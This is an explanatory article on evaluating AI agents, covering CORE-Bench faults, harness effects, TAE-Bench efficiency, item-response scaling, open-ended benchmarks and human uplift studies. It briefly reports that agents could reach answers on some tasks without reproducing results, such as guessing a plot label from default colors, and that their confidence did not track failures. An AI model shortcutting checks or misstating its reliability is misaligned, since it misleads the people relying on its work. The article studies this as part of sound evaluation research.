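In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must report a particular result, such as the highest value in a figure. Its only instructions are in the project's README file, so it has to install the right software and work out which programs to run. Carlini submitted an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code that scored close to the maximum after he corrected some of the scoring. Nadgir and colleagues then reused the 45 tasks to see what else they could learn from them.

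Researchers found problems in 31 of 45 tasks after searching the agents' logs with a tool that uses language models to flag suspicious steps, then checking the flagged and failed tasks by hand. Fifteen tasks had errors. In seven, the scoring could reject valid answers, for instance because the agent hadn't rounded a number. Four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had a wrong answer key. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the result. In one, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess because the plotting software assigns default colors in a fixed order.

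Most of these faults had been hard to see earlier. Weaker agents often got stuck on conflicts between software versions, so they never got far enough to find a shortcut or give a correct answer that the scoring rejected. The makers of a benchmark may learn the most about its faults when they would normally retire it.

For version 1.1, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, which left 39. They tested 20 combinations of model, harness and settings, all since superseded. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, one of four harnesses in the study, and five other combinations each missed only one task. The repairs made the scores more trustworthy but didn't separate the leaders. With 39 tasks, the study treats any gap under 12.4 points as noise, which is a very lenient threshold. But the leaders are only 2.6 points apart, a gap that could also be due to chance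 under the ordinary error formula.

Developers might have tuned their agents to the kinds of paper in CORE-Bench, so the team also built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"). It has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. Twelve combinations, all using OpenAI's Codex harness, scored between 84.2 and 100 percent, so the agents' ability did carry over to other fields. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the set has only nineteen tasks, and the team had dropped five others as faulty after examining failures by these same agents.

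Cost still separated the best agents after accuracy had stopped doing so. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high setting both solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 percent less. Counting tokens gave different results from counting dollars, because token prices differ and some harnesses reuse stored text while others process it again at added cost.

To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each. The more accurate agents also gave more consistent results. The agents passed 93 percent of attempts but reported an average confidence of 32.1 percent, and their confidence identified failures no better than guessing. Confidence fell when commands produced errors along the way, but those errors were unrelated to whether the final answer was correct. A user therefore couldn't have saved time by checking only the low-confidence answers.

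Scores depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting solved 94.9 percent of tasks in Codex and 51.3 percent in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in both CORE-Agent and a third harness, OpenCode, but the two runs had different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. Updating a harness can also change scores. GPT-5.1 was about 40 percent more accurate in one version of Codex than in a later one, where it ran fewer commands and wrote much less. Comparing scores over time therefore requires keeping the old harness as well as the old tasks.

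Some of the difference between harnesses may come from time limits. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the others had 45 minutes. Nine of OpenCode's 20 failures were timeouts. In one failed Claude Code run, Opus 4.6 had already computed the correct value when its time ran out.

### How much work an agent wastes

In November, *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TAE-Bench, which measures efficiency in more detail. Its 191 tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. All 27 models in the study used the same harness and the same 27 tools, so differences between harnesses can't explain the results.

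For each task, people solved the problem independently and then agreed on the facts, intermediate results and states that a solution might need. A program credits each tool call that supplies one of these for the first time, along with earlier calls that made it possible, such as enlarging a receipt before reading it. The *effective interaction rate* is the share of calls that earn credit, averaged over the tasks the model solved. On one task that GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both solved, each model made two calls that earned credit. Sol made three calls in total, for a rate of 67 percent, and DeepSeek made 15, for a rate of 13 percent.

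The benchmark has 148 routine tasks, in which the agent follows stated rules, and 43 strategic ones, in which it has to infer something or test competing explanations. The table shows average calls and tokens per task.

| Model | Routine tasks solved | Calls | Tokens | Strategic tasks solved | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 14.7 | 331,000 | 28 | 26.2 | 934,000 |
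| GPT-6.1 Terra | 138 | 18.6 | 224,000 | 26 | 24.8 | 785,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 138 | 14.9 | 282,000 | 22 | 23.9 | 813,000 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 134 | 32.9 | 827,000 | 28 | 62.4 | 4,850,000 |

Three models tie on the routine tasks, but Terra uses about a third fewer tokens than Astra despite making more calls. Terra makes about two calls per turn, so it reprocesses its growing history less often. On the strategic tasks, Astra and Kimi tie, but Kimi uses more than five times as many tokens. These differences are far larger than the accuracy gaps between the top models, and they affect a company's costs and waiting times.

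The effective interaction rate should be interpreted with more caution. A call that confirms a fact by a second route earns no credit, so a careful agent can score worse than a reckless one that happened to be right. The list of useful facts can also leave out what worthwhile exploration finds. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solves more tasks than Kimi-K3 with fewer calls and tokens, yet its rate is lower. Counts of calls and tokens are cruder measures but easier to interpret.

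Liu and colleagues put the cost of building the benchmark and running the evaluation at about $12,000, or $63 per task. That probably doesn't cover all the human work at professional rates. The 191 tasks have 11,846 listed facts and results, and reviewing each for one minute would take nearly 200 hours.

### Putting many tests on one scale

No single benchmark can separate the models of 2023 from one another and also those of late 2026. An *item-response model*, a method from educational testing, can join several benchmarks that each cover part of the range. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a model of this kind. It gives each AI model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit the published scores:

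expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Suppose every slope is 1. An old model scores 50 percent on an easy test, and a newer one scores 90 percent on the easy test and 20 percent on a hard one. The newest model scores 60 percent on the hard test and never takes the easy one. If the old model's ability is 0, the easy test's difficulty is also 0, and the newer model's ability is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Since the newer model scores only 20 percent on the hard test, that test's difficulty must be 1.39 higher, at 3.58. The newest model's ability is then 3.99. The old and newest models are now on the same scale, although they have no test in common.

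The link between the two tests depends entirely on the model that was run on both. If 8 percent of the easy test's tasks are impossible, a score of 90 percent means the newer model passed nearly 98 percent of the solvable ones. The distance between the older and newer models should then be 3.63 instead of 2.20. When scores are near the ceiling, faulty tasks in one test can therefore distort the scale for the other test too.

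The method takes little extra work because it reuses existing scores, but it can't measure ability beyond the hardest tasks. On a test of n tasks, the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1/(a√(np(1 − p))), where p is the model's success rate and a is the slope. The table shows this error for 500 tasks and a slope of 1.

| Success rate | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 |
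| 90% | 0.15 |
| 98% | 0.32 |
| 99.8% (one failure) | 1.00 |
| 100% | no finite estimate |

If a model passes every task on every benchmark, its scores put no upper limit on its estimated ability, because a higher estimate always fits them slightly better. A statistician can add an assumption that keeps the estimate finite, but that assumption then determines the estimate. Only a harder test can show how much further the model's ability extends.

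A single ability score also assumes that the higher-scoring model is better at every kind of task. In TAE-Bench, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved more routine tasks than Sonnet 5.5 (77.7 against 66.9 percent) but fewer strategic ones (25.6 against 41.9 percent). The second gap could be chance, but if both are real, giving each model one score cannot reproduce them. The index measures only the work its benchmarks cover, and the two models that led it in November still fell short of Epoch's employee standard in Hong's tests.

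### Tests without a top score

Some tests avoid a ceiling by measuring how well an agent does instead of whether it passes. In Vending-Bench, the score is how much money the agent's simulated business has at the end, and a better agent can always earn more.

Such scores can be very noisy, because early luck compounds. A business that grows by 4 percent a week ends the year 65 percent larger than one that grows by 3 percent. One lucky run can also dominate an average. If four runs end with $2,000 and a fifth with $12,000, the mean is $4,000, twice the typical result, with a standard error of $2,000. More runs reduce the noise, but each one takes a whole simulated year. Even a precise result covers only one kind of business, with customers and suppliers that behave as the software's designers decided.

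Optimization tasks give a more direct measure. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, agents try to train a small language model to a set quality in as few training steps as possible. The starting method takes 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. The company tested 18 models in 153 runs. The table shows the best run for five of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run |
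|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Intellect's harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 days |

Every model would have failed a pass-or-fail test with the human record as the pass mark. Measured in steps, Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to the record and Sol Pro closed 34 percent. But the ranking depends on how long the models run. Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 after a day and behind both at the end. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps after a day, and its final lead of 194 comes partly from running three times as long.

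Using each model's best run adds another bias, because models with more runs have more chances of a lucky one. The runs are also expensive, with those on the leaderboard using between 26 million and 2.9 billion tokens. Steps also aren't equally hard to save, since the last hundred before the record are probably much harder than the first hundred.

The greater weakness of the budget-limited NanoGPT speedrun is that it is a single problem. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, primarily because of a strong result on this task and information from Anthropic. METR had also used the task in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. If developers start targeting it, improvements on it will be weaker evidence of general research ability.

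### Measuring people with and without AI

A model can do well when working alone and still be of little help to a person who has to explain the job and check the result. Experiments can measure that help directly by giving the model to some people and not to others.

Nadgir and colleagues tried this with tasks like CORE-Bench's. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person attempted ten papers, five alone and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Random assignment gave every paper at least one attempt of each kind. When working alone, they could search the web but couldn't use AI. Each of the 50 sessions was limited to three hours, for a total of at most 150 hours.

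Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The reported standard error implies a 95 percent interval of about 1.6 to 2.8. The true speed-up was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the time limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything after the initial setup, so the person's effort may have fallen by much more than half.

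The participants were study authors and knew when they had access to AI, which may have affected how they worked. The papers also suited agents well because they had public data, clear numerical targets and expected computing times under 45 minutes. The experiment measured speed but didn't establish whether each reproduction was correct, and it couldn't measure what a person learns by reproducing a paper by hand.

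People willing to work without AI are becoming harder to find. METR's first experiment, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 percent. When METR began a larger experiment that August, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to give up AI. Becker and colleagues believe this made the measured speed-up too low, since the developers who expected to gain most from AI were the most likely to decline. The larger experiment also paid less, which may have discouraged others. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

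A newer design lets everyone use AI and varies the model. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

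That is a large difference for two models released only months apart, but it comes from one task with a clear numerical score, and agents tend to be strongest on such tasks. It also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Researchers could chain such comparisons from one generation of models to the next, but the errors would build up. Five comparisons with an error of 20 percent each would have a combined error of about 45 percent.

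A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, estimates that a broader test would cost about $10,000 for each new model. Engineers would use AI on 50 tasks, spending an average of an hour on each. The post also recommends having two or three engineers do every task, which would double or triple the cost, and suggests that experts in a field such as cybersecurity could cost ten times as much. The plan avoids recruiting people to work without AI by estimating how long they would have taken, for example 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. But METR's checks of its own task lengths showed that such estimates can be far off.
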